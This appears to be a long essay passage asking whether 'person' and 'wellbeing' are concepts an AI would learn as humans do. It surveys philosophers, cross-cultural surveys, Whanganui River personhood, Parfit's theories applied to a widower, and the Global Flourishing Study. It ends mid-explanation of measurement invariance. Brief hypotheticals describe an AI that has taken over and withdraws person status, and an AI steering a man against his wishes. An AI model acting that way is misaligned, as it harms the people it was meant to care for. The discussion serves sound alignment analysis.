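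In *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, Béna and Goodman (2025) found that parts of their networks specialized only when features of the environment were clearly separable, and mainly when resources were tight. Wentworth's argument for natural abstractions also relies on limited capacity. If the same pattern holds in large systems, a system with plenty of capacity would have less need to divide things up as we do. Béna and Goodman's networks were deliberately simple, so this is only a reason for caution.

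### Recognizing a face and knowing what a person is

A vision network could detect every face in a crowd without having any information about what those people want, or that they want anything. It would also detect the faces on posters and shop-window dummies. Its makers could train it to ignore those, but it would then be learning a distinction that people had drawn.

One can also know what a person is without recognizing faces by sight. Arcaro and colleagues' face-deprived monkeys later joined ordinary social groups and fitted in normally, even though their face areas never became as strong as those of other monkeys. In *Face shape processing via visual-to-auditory sensory substitution*, Arbel, Heimler and Amedi (2022) taught adults who had been blind from birth to recognize faces from sounds that encoded the faces' shapes. After training, brain areas that respond to faces in sighted people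 responded more to the trained faces than to other shapes conveyed in the same way.

Those adults had learned what people were from voices, touch and conversation long before the training, and their concept of a person picks out the same beings as a sighted person's does. This supports the natural abstraction argument more directly than the findings about newborns and blobs, because it suggests that a learner can reach the concept from different evidence. But the adults had human brains and grew up among people who could tell them who was in the room.

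## Who counts as a person: philosophers' criteria, surveys and law

Someone who can identify every human may still not know which beings are persons, meaning beings with a claim to decent treatment. Philosophers have argued for more than three centuries about what makes a being a person. If "person" is a natural abstraction, their criteria should pick out roughly the same beings, and so should people in distant cultures.

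### Locke's parrot and Warren's space traveler

In *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding*, John Locke distinguished a "man", meaning a human being, from a "person". A man is an animal with a certain form. Locke was confident that people would call a creature of human shape a man even if it had no more reason than a cat, and would call a parrot that philosophized a very intelligent parrot. He defined a person as a thinking being that can "consider itself as itself", the same thinking thing at different times and places. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Locke on Personal Identity*, this leaves open the possibility of persons who are not human.

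Locke was interested in persons largely because of questions about blame. He called "person" a forensic term, one for assigning actions and their merit, and applied it only to intelligent agents capable of law, happiness and misery. He thought that punishing someone for a thought they were never conscious of would be like punishing a man for what his twin did. On his view, a person therefore extends only as far into the past as their consciousness does. Locke also allowed that one consciousness might unite different substances into a single person, so a computer copy that was conscious of someone's past as its own might qualify as that person.

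Mary Anne Warren (1973), in *On the Moral and Legal Status of Abortion*, argued that "human" has a genetic sense and a moral one, and that people slide between them. To find out what the moral sense requires, she imagined a space traveler who meets unfamiliar beings on another planet and has to decide whether they are people or a possible source of food. The traveler should look for five traits:

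1. consciousness, and in particular the capacity to feel pain
2. reasoning, meaning the ability to solve new and fairly complex problems
3. activity that neither genes nor outside forces directly control
4. communication about indefinitely many topics
5. a concept of oneself.

Warren did not think a being had to meet all five criteria to be a person. She thought the first two might well be enough, and that anything that met none was certainly not a person. This makes "person" a cluster concept, but she believed that nearly everyone shares it. If her opponents rejected the criteria, she wrote, the two sides would probably have irreconcilable conceptual schemes and no objective way to settle the dispute.

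### Dennett's six conditions

*Conditions of Personhood*, a 1976 paper by the philosopher Daniel Dennett, sets out six conditions for being a person, most of which build on the ones before. A person must be rational, it must have mental states that others can ascribe to it, and others must take a certain attitude toward it. Dennett treated these three conditions as a package and held that anything meets them if we can predict its behavior by assuming that it has beliefs and desires. This standard is so low that a chess computer meets it. Within narrow limits, so does a potted ivy, because we can predict how it will grow by assuming that it wants to reach the light.

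The fourth condition is reciprocity. A person can take the same attitude toward others and have beliefs about their beliefs. Dennett discussed a dog that wanted its owner's chair. It scratched at the front door, and when the owner got up to let it out, it ran back and took the chair. The dog may have meant to make its owner falsely believe it wanted to go out, or it may just have learned that scratching makes the owner walk to the door.

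Dennett's next condition is language, because a speaker who means something has to intend the listener to recognize that intention. The last is a special kind of self-consciousness, which lets people ask what their reasons are and argue themselves into wanting something different. Dennett could think of no other animal that does this, and he accepted that small children don't either.

Dennett still refused to say that a being who met all six conditions would be a person. He thought the concept describes an ideal that real people only approximate, so any threshold would be arbitrary. In his view, doubts arise exactly where the answer matters most, because evidence that someone did wrong knowingly and freely is also a reason to doubt that they are fully a person.

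### A newborn, a patient, a chimpanzee and a company

The table applies each set of criteria to four cases, some of which the philosophers did not discuss themselves.

| Case | Locke | Warren | Dennett |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newborn | Not yet | Very nearly | No |
| Adult with severe dementia | Doubtful | Partly | Not in the moral sense |
| Chimpanzee | Only if it thinks of itself over time | Very nearly, perhaps fully | No, for lack of language |
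| Corporation | No | No | At most, as a group made up of persons |

In a 1982 postscript, Warren accepted that a newborn is not much more like a person than a fetus is just before birth, and that killing a newborn is therefore not murder. She thought it was still almost never justified in her own society, because newborns are so close to being persons and because other people want to raise them. She said that killing dolphins, whales and chimpanzees also requires a very strong justification, because they too are close to being persons. Chimpanzees may actually qualify as persons under her criteria, since they feel pain and solve new problems, and she thought those two traits might be enough.

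A woman with severe dementia may not recognize her daughter or remember getting married, but she can still feel cold and enjoy music. By Locke's definition, the person who got married may no longer exist. Dennett distinguished a metaphysical notion of a person, roughly an intelligent agent who is conscious and has feelings, from a moral notion, an agent who has rights and can be held responsible. When a court declares a man insane, it takes away his accountability and most of his rights, but the people around him mostly treat him as they did before. The woman's family might similarly keep treating her as a person long after she can no longer be held responsible for her actions.

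A corporation can own property and a court can fine it, but it feels no pain. Dennett noted that John Rawls, in his theory of justice, allowed business firms, churches and teams to count as persons, and suggested that a person of this kind is made up of persons in the metaphysical sense.

All three philosophers would count a healthy adult as a person, just as rival theories of species agree that practically everyone now alive is human. But the hard cases for "person" include patients in every hospital, while those for "human" are mostly extinct or hypothetical. An AI that cared only about beings who met Dennett's criteria for a person would have no reason to keep a baby alive except that the parents wanted it to, or that the baby would later become a person. Most people would say this AI had misunderstood what a person is, even if it had understood Dennett's criteria correctly.

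### Surveys of what minds can do

Warren offered no evidence that people share her concept of a person. Psychologists have since collected some by asking people what they think various beings can feel and do.

In *Dimensions of Mind Perception*, Gray, Gray and Wegner (2007) surveyed more than 2,000 people online. Respondents compared pairs of characters on capacities such as feeling pain or planning. The 13 characters included a baby, a chimpanzee, a robot, God and the respondent. The researchers found two groups of capacities whose ratings rose and fell together. *Experience* includes feeling hunger, pain and pleasure, and *agency* includes planning and self-control. According to a textbook summary, Macmillan's *Dimensions of Mind Perception*, respondents credited normal adults with both, but a man in a persistent vegetative state with only some experience and very little agency. They gave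 the baby a lot of experience and little agency, and God a lot of agency and little experience.

People were also more reluctant to harm characters they rated higher in experience, and thought characters they rated higher in agency deserved more punishment for doing wrong. This helps explain why the philosophers disagree. Locke and Dennett wanted to know who can be held responsible for their actions, which depends on agency, while Warren began her list with the capacity to feel pain, which is a kind of experience. The newborn and the woman with dementia have experience but little agency, so they fit poorly under any definition designed to assign blame.

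The two dimensions may partly result from the choice of characters. Weisman, Dweck and Markman (2017), in *Rethinking people's conceptions of mental life*, argued that they might capture how people think beings differ from one another, but not how people think a mind is put together. A survey that compares a baby with God will mostly pick up the differences between babies and God. Weisman and colleagues therefore tested more directly which capacities people think go together. If people who think a beetle can feel pain also tend to think it gets hungry, but are no more likely to think it has memories, then pain and hunger belong in one group and memory in another. Their four studies found three groups, which they called body (which includes hunger), heart (which includes emotions such as pride) and mind (which includes remembering). Each group contains both experience and agency.

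In 2021, members of the same group reported a much wider test, with 711 adults and 693 children aged 6 to 12 in the United States, Ghana, Thailand, China and Vanuatu. They asked simple questions about humans, animals and other things, such as whether beetles get hungry, remember things or feel love. In all five countries, adults and children separated thinking from bodily sensation. Social and emotional abilities formed a third group in some places but were grouped with the body or the mind in others.

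That is fairly good evidence that people converge on part of what makes someone a person. The exception is a problem for the natural abstraction argument, because love, pride and shame are a large part of what people care about in one another. A learner could classify hunger and memory as everyone does and still have to choose among several human ways of classifying love.

Another team asked 1,025 children and adolescents and 190 adults, in 33 communities across 15 countries, whether animals have thoughts and feelings. In every community, people tended to think that only humans have human-like thoughts. Opinions varied more on whether animals have human-like feelings.

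People also seem to agree about how a mind develops. The Association for Psychological Science's *Across Cultures, People Share Beliefs on How Children's Minds Grow* reports that people in six countries believed that perception comes early in life and the ability to reflect and evaluate comes later. One of the researchers warned that six countries are too few to show that the belief is universal. If it is, people everywhere would accept most of what Warren said about a newborn's abilities, but most would still call killing one murder, so agreement about the newborn's mind does not settle what people owe the newborn.

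### Animals as persons

Luhrmann (2021) observes in *Mind* that all ethnographies describe people who think, feel and hope, but that societies differ in what they believe thought can do and where they draw the boundary between the mind and the world. According to The Open Encyclopedia of Anthropology, Marcel Mauss argued in 1938 that something like a self is present everywhere, though not always expressed by the words "me" or "I".

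Some of the widest differences over who counts as a person are in the Amazon. The anthropologist Philippe Descola lived with the Achuar of Ecuador in the 1970s. The Achuar believe that many plants and animals have souls like their own, and hunters treat their prey as relatives by marriage. Several other Amazonian peoples believe that peccaries and jaguars see themselves as human, have their own social life, and only look like animals to us.

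This seems to be a disagreement more about what peccaries are like than about what a person is. The peccary counts as a person because it supposedly has a point of view and a place in a society, and Locke might have agreed if he had believed the same about peccaries. An AI could therefore share the concept of a person and still care about different beings, because it had different beliefs about which beings qualify. Evidence could help to settle that kind of disagreement.

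Many peoples' names for themselves mean "people" or "the people", including Inuit and Diné, the Navajo's own name. These names are weak evidence that outsiders did not count as fully human, though some writers have inferred this. The German word *deutsch* also comes from an old word for "people", but people don't generally treat its origin as evidence of what Germans think of foreigners.

### Rating other people as less human

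Experiments on dehumanization provide more direct evidence. Nour Kteily, Emile Bruneau and colleagues showed Americans the familiar drawing of an ape-like ancestor turning by stages into an upright human, and asked them to place various groups along it. On average, participants placed Muslims lower than Americans. They presumably knew that Muslims belong to the human species, so they were using the drawing to rank people within it. In other experiments, people more readily attributed emotions such as remorse and nostalgia to their own group than to outsiders, but the difference was smaller for fear and pleasure. Remorse and nostalgia are much like the emotions that cultures classify differently.

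These results could mean that people have a narrower concept of a person than they admit, or that they know exactly who is a person and are expressing contempt. Dennett quotes Thomas Nagel's remark that someone can be extremely hostile to another and still treat them as a person. A guard who humiliates a prisoner relies on the prisoner's ability to feel humiliated.

The second explanation makes convergence more likely but inherited care less likely, since the guard, like a fraudster who preys on pensioners, understands people accurately and uses that understanding to harm them. Human writing also contains many descriptions of other people as vermin, and a model that predicts text has to learn when people talk that way.

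### A river becomes a legal person

The New Zealand Parliament's *Te Awa Tupua (Whanganui River Claims Settlement) Act 2017* made the Whanganui River a legal person. The Act gave effect to a 2014 settlement of Māori claims against the Crown, which were largely about how the Crown had gained control of the river. According to the New Zealand Parliament's *Te Awa Tupua (Whanganui River Claims Settlement) Bill*, the grievances included the removal of minerals and the diversion of the headwaters for hydroelectric power.

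Under the Act, the river has all the rights, powers, duties and liabilities of a legal person. Since it cannot act for itself, two people act in its name. The *iwi* (Māori tribes) with interests in the river nominate one, and a minister nominates the other on behalf of the Crown. Their office is meant to be the river's "human face". The Act does not affect existing private property rights or create rights to water, unless it expressly provides otherwise.

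Kelly (2020) describes this as the first time any country had granted legal personhood to a river. New Zealand had already granted the same status to Te Urewera, a mountainous region, in 2014. Community Law compares the status to that of a registered company, which has a legal identity separate from its shareholders.

The Act did not change the water, so someone who studied only the river could not have found out that it was a legal person. They would have had to read the statute, as with Lyon's official city limits. But Parliament did not see itself as inventing everything. One section of the Act recognizes the river as "an indivisible and living whole", and a separate section declares it a legal person. The local Māori regarded the river as an ancestor before the Act and independently of it.

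### Personhood as a bundle of obligations

Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, argue in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) that all personhood is conferred in this way. They think societies make and remake the concept when they need it to solve a problem. They define personhood as a bundle of rights and responsibilities attached to something that others can identify and hold to account.

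They compare personhood to property. A farmer can have the right to use land but not to sell it, because communities divide up the rights that make up ownership. In the same way, a society could let an AI sign contracts and make it pay for damage without giving it a vote or deciding whether it is conscious.

Leibo and colleagues take their clearest example from maritime law. A ship can do enormous harm while its owner is abroad or hidden behind a chain of companies, so courts allow people to sue the ship itself. If nobody pays the claim, the court can have the ship sold. Leibo and colleagues suggest that a similar arrangement might work for an AI that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running after its owner has died.

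Leibo and colleagues also draw on history. Aristotle did not think women or slaves could take part in the moral and political life of the city. Classical Confucianism puts duties to family and community at the center of the bundle, where modern Western societies put individual rights. Leibo and colleagues conclude that personhood cannot consist of any single property. They reject rationality as the criterion because the river has none and could never consent to a dam. They reject consciousness partly because people apply it inconsistently, debating an AI's rights if it might be conscious but demanding impossible proof of consciousness before holding it responsible.

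The argument succeeds for legal status. A society can give something the standing of a person without believing that it thinks or feels, as some have done with rivers and with ships, which courts can arrest. But a ship needs no protection from torture because it can't feel, so these examples don't show that thinking and feeling are irrelevant to how we should treat beings that do think and feel.

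Slavery is a harder problem for the view that community recognition makes someone a person. On that view, enslaved people were not persons in societies that refused to recognize them, and abolitionists who said otherwise were mistaken. Leibo and colleagues deny that their view is relativist. They argue that people can always criticize one set of norms by appealing to another, or by showing that a norm does harm. But slavery harmed enslaved people because they could suffer and had lives of their own to lose, whether or not their society recognized them as persons.

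One can therefore accept that the status of a person is conferred and still think that the capacities it is based on are natural. Pain is a good candidate for a natural capacity. An injured animal cries out, guards the wound, avoids the place where it was hurt and shows signs of stress in its blood. An observer can often infer the pain from any one of these, which is roughly the redundancy condition on natural latents. A concept of oneself is a weaker candidate because it is harder to detect in a being that cannot talk.

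Dennett's distinction between the metaphysical and moral notions of a person gives this reply some support, since he thought that only a being with a mind could be a person in the moral sense. But he would not have accepted all of it, because he concluded that the two notions lie on a single continuum and that no objective test can establish whether something really has beliefs. People who agree about a chimpanzee's pain could also still disagree about how much it matters compared with a child's.

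It matters a great deal whether the care an AI inherits is for those with the status of a person or for those with certain capacities. Leibo and colleagues expect power to influence who gets the status, and an AI that had taken over would have most of the power. A government that promises to protect all its citizens can keep its promise while persecuting a minority if it first takes away their citizenship. An AI that cared about everyone with the status of a person could do the same to all of us. An AI that cared about anyone who can suffer could not get around its concern by changing the law. Its concern would cover the newborn, the woman with dementia, the chimpanzee and about a billion and a half cattle.

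## Three theories of wellbeing applied to one life

An AI that cared about everyone who can suffer would know whom to help, but it would still need some idea of what makes a life go well. Philosophers use "wellbeing" for whatever is good for a person in itself. The Happier Lives Institute's *The philosophy of wellbeing* (2025) points out that wealth doesn't qualify, because it is valuable only as a means to something else.

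Wellbeing looks less natural than "tree" or "human" partly because it is evaluative. Calling a life good for someone implies that it is worth wanting for them, while calling a plant a tree implies no such judgment. Wellbeing is also a *theory-laden concept*, meaning that nobody can apply it to hard cases without first choosing between rival theories of what it is. Biologists have rival theories of species too, but those all classify practically everyone now alive as human, whereas theories of wellbeing can differ on how well an ordinary widower's life is going.

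### Parfit's three families

Derek Parfit's *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best* (1984), an appendix to his book *Reasons and Persons*, sorts theories of wellbeing into three families. According to *hedonism*, the best life for someone is the happiest one. According to *desire theories*, it is the life that best fulfills the person's desires. According to *objective-list theories*, some things are good or bad for people whether or not they want them. Parfit includes knowledge, being a good parent and developing one's abilities among the good things, and betrayal, deception and the loss of liberty among the bad.

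Theories within each family differ. Parfit denied that all pleasures share a distinctive feeling, because quenching a strong thirst feels nothing like reading a tragedy. He thought pleasures have only one thing in common, which is that people want them while having them.

Desire theorists have to decide which desires count. Parfit imagined meeting a stranger with an apparently fatal disease and strongly wanting him to recover. If the stranger recovers and Parfit never hears of it, Parfit's life has not gone better. A more plausible theory counts only desires about one's own life, but even these can be fulfilled or frustrated without the person knowing. Suppose an exile wanted above all to be a good parent, and his mistakes ruin his children's lives after he has lost touch with them. On this theory his life has gone worse. A hedonist would say that what happened to his children cannot harm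 him if he never hears of it.

### One man and three kinds of help

Suppose Martin is sixty and lives alone. Since his wife died he has spent most of his days in front of the television. He wants a bigger screen, better whisky and no visitors. A capable AI wants his life to go well and can help in three ways:

1. It can put an implant in his brain that keeps him deeply content until he dies, while machines feed and wash him.
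2. It can give him whatever he now asks for.
3. It can gradually draw him into a club that restores old boats, where he would make friends and learn to navigate, though at present he wants neither.

Suppose also that after two years the boat club would make Martin happier than the whisky and television could, but much less happy than the implant would.

| Theory | Best for Martin | Worst for Martin |
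|---|---|---|
| Hedonism | The implant | Whatever he asks for |
| Desire theory (present desires) | Whatever he asks for | The implant or the club, whichever he minds more |
| Desire theory (informed desires) | Whatever he would want if he knew all the facts | Whatever he would then want least |
| Objective list | Probably the club | The implant |

The last row includes "probably" because Parfit also listed manipulation among the bad things, and an AI that steers a man toward friends he has said he doesn't want comes close to manipulating him. Some list theorists count running one's own life as a good in itself. If they gave it enough weight, they could prefer that the AI grant Martin's requests.

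Desire theories also have trouble with an AI that can create desires. Parfit imagined injecting someone with a drug that causes an extremely strong craving for another dose every morning. The doses are free and always available, and they bring neither pleasure nor pain. A theory that adds up fulfilled desires implies that the injection is a benefit, because it creates a strong new desire every day, which the next dose fulfills. Parfit found this implausible and suggested counting only people's preferences about their lives as a whole, or about large parts of them. Martin would presumably prefer not to be an addict, so that version correctly implies that the injection would not benefit him.

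### The experience machine

Many people think hedonism must be wrong if it recommends the implant, and the best-known argument against hedonism uses a similar device. Robert Nozick (1974), in *The Experience Machine*, imagined people floating in a tank with electrodes attached to their brains, convinced that they are writing a great novel or making a friend. He thought we would refuse to plug in because we want to do these things, not just experience doing them. In a 1989 version, he described a happy person whose apparent admirers snicker in private and whose seemingly loving children secretly detest them, a life few of us would want for our own children.

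Most people do refuse to plug in. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* reports that 84% of participants in one study and 71% in another refused. But about a third of those who refused in the first study had ignored the terms of the thought experiment, for example by worrying that the machine might break down. In a third study, failures of imagination affected 39% of the ordinary people who chose reality and 46% of the philosophers.

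Even if most people refused the machine after thinking carefully, that would not prove hedonism false. Most people also value wealth, but it doesn't follow that everyone should. The encyclopedia suggests a more modest argument, that so many people care about reality because it is in fact valuable, though a hedonist can try to explain their answers in other ways. A language model could learn to predict very accurately who would refuse the machine. If it applied a hedonist definition of wellbeing, it would classify those refusals as a prejudice that keeps people from what is best for them.

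### Wants that hardship has shaped

Giving Martin what he asks for seems more respectful, but what people ask for depends on what they have learned to expect. Philosophers call wants that have shrunk to fit someone's circumstances *adaptive preferences*. A woman whose family never let her go to school may ask for a better stove rather than lessons. An AI that provided the stove would fulfill her desires. If she has also grown content with her life, a hedonist might see little to improve. An objective-list theorist could still hold that education would be good for her.

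The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* describes a milder case. A young orphan has trained as a monk since early childhood. When his monastery offers him work outside as a cook or a gardener, he has no conception of either life, so he stays. He might well have been better off outside.

The usual remedy is to count what people would want if they knew all the relevant facts. In the philosopher Peter Railton's version, we imagine the monk as perfectly informed and rational, and ask what he would then want his actual self to choose. That may be enough to help the monk, but the woman might learn every fact about schooling and still sincerely conclude that it isn't for people like her. Ten years of education would inform her better, but would also change the values she uses to judge the result.

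### What better prediction leaves open

Suppose the AI can forecast exactly how content Martin would be with each kind of help, what he would ask for each day, and how he would later feel about the help. A hedonist and an objective-list theorist could accept this forecast and still recommend different kinds of help.

Prediction matters a great deal once someone has chosen a theory, but it can't show which theory to choose. Parfit called the form of hedonism he discussed and the desire theory about one's own life "purely descriptive", because they depend only on what a person wants or would want given full knowledge of ordinary facts. An AI that had adopted either one could work out what was best for Martin.

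Parfit borrows an example from John Rawls of a man who could make great progress in a useful branch of mathematics but prefers to spend his life counting the blades of grass on various lawns. He knows all the facts and does not change his mind. A desire theory implies that counting grass could be best for him. Many people find that absurd, even though they have the same information about him as those who accept it.

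Martin's own later opinion may not settle the question either, because each kind of help could produce a man who approves of it. Parfit noticed the same problem in choosing between going to a party and staying home to read *King Lear*, since he might be glad of whichever he chose. He proposed comparing how strong the gladness would be. That works for an evening out, but an implant could presumably make Martin gladder than any boat club could.

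### Facts and values in the science of wellbeing

Researchers who measure wellbeing face the same choice of theory. In *Can the science of well-being be objective?*, the philosopher Anna Alexandrova calls many of their findings *mixed claims*, which state an empirical relation between things when the definition of at least one of them depends on a value judgment. For example, researchers have found that people with long commutes have lower wellbeing. Scientists can check this against stress hormones, bad moods and what commuters report, but someone first has to decide what counts as wellbeing.

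According to Alexandrova, psychologists measure wellbeing in three ways. Some measure the balance of good and bad feelings from moment to moment. Others ask people how satisfied they are with their lives overall. A third group looks for good functioning, including competence, relationships and a sense of meaning. With his implant, Martin would score very well on the first measure and very badly on the third. Researchers who run international wellbeing surveys also have to choose among these measures before they can compare countries.

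The philosopher Ernest Nagel thought science could avoid such value judgments. He distinguished *appraising* something, which means judging it by an ideal one endorses, from *estimating* how far it has the features of some ideal, which requires no endorsement. A psychologist could estimate Martin's condition by all three measures and publish the scores without endorsing any of the measures. Alexandrova would keep mixed claims in science, and thinks they can be objective if researchers state their value assumptions openly and consult the people affected. Even if Nagel is right about science, an AI that acts on its care can't use his solution. It can estimate several kinds of wellbeing, but it has to choose which one, or which mixture, to promote.

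Alexandrova also argues that the meaning of "wellbeing" changes with context. In *Is there a single concept of well-being?*, she writes that a development economist, a doctor and a close friend use different standards to judge whether someone is doing well. The economist may ask whether a family has enough to eat, while the friend wants to know whether the marriage is happy. She also thinks the general theories are too abstract to show whether, for example, a quality-of-life questionnaire for diabetes patients measures their wellbeing.

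*Against Contextualism About Prudential Discourse* rejects her claim about the meaning of the word. In *Capabilitarian Well-Being and the Limits of Contextualism*, Ana Gavran Miloš (2026) responds with a single framework based on the capability approach, which judges people's lives by what they are actually able to do and be.

An AI could learn the word "wellbeing" even if Alexandrova is right. "Tall" also depends on context, and a language model can learn that a tall child is shorter than a short building. But people pick a standard of wellbeing to suit a purpose, such as deciding whether a patient can go home. They have no established standard for deciding what should happen to everyone for the rest of time.

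### Choosing a model of Martin

Charlie Steiner, who objected that there are too many natural abstractions, also argues that no person has one true set of values for an AI to learn. A human being is a physical system that, under the right conditions, behaves roughly like an agent with goals. To infer those goals, an AI has to decide which parts of the world count as the person, how to treat contradictions, and how to extend the person's wants to new situations. Steiner thinks there is no single correct way to make these decisions.

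Martin might ask for whisky every evening and regret it every morning. On one model of him, the evening request is what he wants, and the regret is only an after-effect of drinking. On another, the regret is his real view, and the craving is something that happens to him. Both models could predict his drinking equally well. Steiner argues that even someone who knew the exact state of Martin's brain could reasonably draw different conclusions about what he wants.

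One reply is that this shows only that a person's values are hard to infer, not that the person has none. Besides behavior, an AI could use evidence about the brain and human evolution, which might rule out many models and show, for instance, that Martin's craving works the same way as other addictions. But someone would still have to decide whether to discount addictive cravings, the question that Parfit's drug example began with. Steiner's argument is a strong objection to the idea that careful observation will uncover a unique answer, but a weaker reason for despair, because several acceptable models of Martin could all agree that he doesn't want to burn his hand. His argument also fits with Wentworth's doubt that "human values" are as natural as the things people value.

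### Wellbeing as a network

Michael Bishop, a philosopher at Florida State University, thinks wellbeing is a real pattern that scientists can study. In *The Network Theory of Well-Being* (2012), he describes a woman called Felicity who has a happy relationship, close friends, a sport she enjoys and a successful career. These support one another. Her optimism helps her at work, success at work makes her more optimistic, and her friends make her more generous, which makes her a better friend. Bishop thinks wellbeing is being in such a self-sustaining network of feelings, attitudes, traits and successes, or at least having parts of one.

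Bishop presents this network as one of Boyd's homeostatic property clusters, the kind of thing Boyd took a species to be. He relies on psychological findings about the separate links. People whom experimenters had put in a good mood, for example, rated candidates in a practice job interview more highly. In another study, outgoing people tended to have more positive feelings and were more satisfied with their lives ten years later. Bishop admits that someone could dispute any single link, but thinks something like the whole network exists.

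If Bishop is right, wellbeing would be a much better candidate for a natural abstraction. Someone who knew only about Felicity's friendships could make a good guess about her mood and her work. The theory also leads to sensible advice about Martin. The implant would produce one pleasant feeling that supports nothing else in his life, while the boat club would give him friends, skills and confidence that reinforce each other. That advice depends on whether Martin can thrive among friends. Bishop describes a misanthrope, Arthur, who can't, and who gains nothing from merely having a friend. Whether Martin is like Arthur is a factual question that a capable AI could answer.

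The pattern is probably clearer in some lives than in others. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *The Good Life*, a largely admiring review of Bishop's later book on the theory, finds it plausible that the best and worst lives form networks of this kind. This is less clear for average lives, since many people do well at work and badly at home. Bishop expects borderline cases in which there is no fact about whether someone is in a positive network.

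A bigger problem is that bad lives can sustain themselves too. Martin drinks because he is lonely, and his drinking keeps people away. An AI that looked for self-sustaining patterns would find this one as easily as Felicity's. To distinguish them, Bishop says a network is positive if relatively many of its parts feel good, lead to good feelings, or are things the person or their culture values. That brings pleasure and people's values back into the definition. It also brings back the problem of adaptive preferences, because the woman who never went to school may be cheerful, have close friends and live in a community that approves of her life.

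Bishop's account of how strong a network is could also mislead an AI. In *Feelin' Groovy*, a short summary of the theory, he says that the better people's networks can survive difficult circumstances, the more wellbeing they have. For ordinary people that is a reasonable measure of a secure life. But an AI that maximized it might produce people whom nothing could upset, not even the death of their children.

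The review's final question is why anyone should care about the pattern. Even if Bishop's theory explains the findings of psychology better than Aristotle's account of a good life does, a parent might still want Aristotle's kind of life for a child. Bishop replies in *The Normative and the Descriptive* that everyone already agrees wellbeing is valuable, so if wellbeing is a positive network, then positive networks are valuable. He declines to explain why they are, because that would require a general theory of value, which he compares to a "burning zeppelin". His reply works only for people who already accept that "wellbeing" refers to these networks. An AI could describe the networks perfectly and still use "wellbeing" to mean pleasure.

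### Hunger, pain and isolation

A simpler reply is that the theories usually agree about what people need. Hunger hurts, hungry people want food, and a starving person can't do much to gain knowledge or raise children. Isolation makes most people unhappy, goes against their wishes and deprives them of friendship. Bishop argues that if his theory is true, hedonism and the informed desire theory are approximately true too, because people in positive networks tend to be happy and to want what keeps the network going.

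Parfit ended his survey by suggesting that each side may have seen only half the truth. Perhaps knowledge and love have no value for someone who takes no pleasure in them, and many pleasures have no value without something like knowledge or love. On this combined view, the implant would do Martin little good, and the boat club would benefit him only if he came to want what it offers.

This agreement is most useful if an AI's care is modest, as in Christiano's argument. A system that used a tiny share of its resources to keep people fed, safe and in each other's company would benefit them according to all three theories, so it would not need to choose between them.

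But the theories agree mainly because people can do only so much for each other. Nobody can yet give someone a lifetime of contentment directly, so people who want to make others happy have to provide food, medicine and company, which those others also want. Martin's implant would remove that limit. A hedonist and an objective-list theorist would both bring soup to a sick neighbor, so, as with rival concepts of "human", we could not tell from ordinary acts of kindness which theory an AI had learned.

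The theories already conflict in some real cases. Parfit recounts that Freud, near the end of his life, refused pain-killing drugs because he would rather think in torment than be confused and euphoric. Someone who cared only about how pleasant Freud's experiences were would have wanted him to take the drugs, while someone who cared about his wishes would have let him refuse. Dying patients still make this choice, and an AI that could tell them exactly how much each dose would dull their pain and their thinking would still have to decide whether to respect a refusal.

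## The Global Flourishing Study and other measurements of wellbeing across cultures

Ordinary people might agree about what makes a life go well even though philosophers disagree about what wellbeing is. Psychologists look for this agreement by giving people in many countries the same questionnaire. If "wellbeing" is a natural abstraction, answers to the different questions should correlate with one another in much the same way in Nigeria as in Japan.

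### Twelve questions in 22 countries

The Global Flourishing Study is a survey that the polling company Gallup carries out for researchers at Harvard and Baylor universities. *The Global Flourishing Study* (VanderWeele, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) describes its first wave, in which 202,898 adults took part, mostly during 2023. They came from 22 countries and territories on six continents, which together hold nearly half the world's population but include no low-income country. The samples ranged from 1,473 people in Turkey to 38,312 in the United States.

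The study's researchers plan to question the same people every year until 2027. The first two waves of data have been open to everyone since April 2026, according to Baylor University's *World's Largest Study of Human Flourishing Opens Its Data to the Public* (2026). Until April 2027, researchers who want the third wave must register their plans in advance, as the Center for Open Science's *Access to Data and Tools for Researchers* explains.

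The study's main index averages twelve answers, each scored from 0 to 10. Two questions cover each of six areas: happiness and life satisfaction, physical and mental health, meaning and purpose, character, relationships, and money. The character questions ask whether people always act to promote good and whether they can give up some happiness now for more later. The money questions ask how often people worry about monthly expenses and about safety, food or housing.

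Married people scored 7.34 on average and divorced people 6.85. Employees scored 7.20, against 6.51 for people looking for work. People who attended religious services more than once a week scored 7.67, against 6.86 for those who never went. These are comparisons between different people, so they don't show that getting married or finding a job would raise anyone's score. The gaps vary widely by country. Employees scored 1.50 points higher than people looking for work in the United States but only 0.09 higher in Kenya, and in India and Tanzania married people scored lower than single people.

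The results for age worried VanderWeele and colleagues most. Across the 22 countries, scores were flat between ages 18 and 49 and then rose, though in Poland and Tanzania older people mostly scored lower than younger ones. Older research had found that satisfaction was high in youth, dipped in middle age and then recovered. VanderWeele and colleagues think young people are doing worse than young people used to. More waves of the study are needed to show whether today's young adults will catch up as they get older.

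Some researchers count money as part of wellbeing and others as a means to it, so the study reports each country's average with and without the two money questions. The ranking of countries changes considerably depending on which average is used.

| Country or territory | Average without money | Position | Average with money | Position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesia | 8.47 | 1 | 8.10 | 1 |
| Mexico | 8.19 | 2 | 7.64 | 4 |
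| Israel | 8.00 | 4 | 7.87 | 2 |
| Brazil | 7.63 | 9 | 7.02 | 15 |
| India | 7.43 | 12 | 6.87 | 19 |
| Hong Kong | 7.17 | 16 | 7.12 | 11 |
| Sweden | 7.04 | 18 | 7.10 | 13 |
| Japan | 5.93 | 22 | 5.89 | 22 |

The choice of questions also affects how countries compare. Many rich countries do well on financial security and on questions that ask people to rate their lives overall, but report less meaning and poorer relationships than middle-income countries such as Indonesia and Mexico. One common overall rating, Cantril's ladder, asks people to place their lives between the worst and the best possible life for them. *Life Satisfaction is More Strongly Correlated with Flourishing Than Cantril's Ladder* reports that these answers follow the flourishing index less closely than ratings of life satisfaction do.

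VanderWeele and colleagues refuse to call their lists rankings. People in different countries may understand a translated question differently or use the scale differently, and Gallup questioned them at different times of year.

### How equally well-off groups get different averages

Comparing averages is fair only if a questionnaire measures the same thing on the same scale in every group. Researchers call this condition *measurement invariance*. To test it, they usually assume that each answer depends on a person's underlying wellbeing in a simple way, apart from random error:

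answer = intercept + loading × wellbeing

The *loading* is how far the answer rises when wellbeing rises by one point. The *intercept* is a fixed amount that moves everyone's answers up or down. Researchers then test for three levels of invariance:

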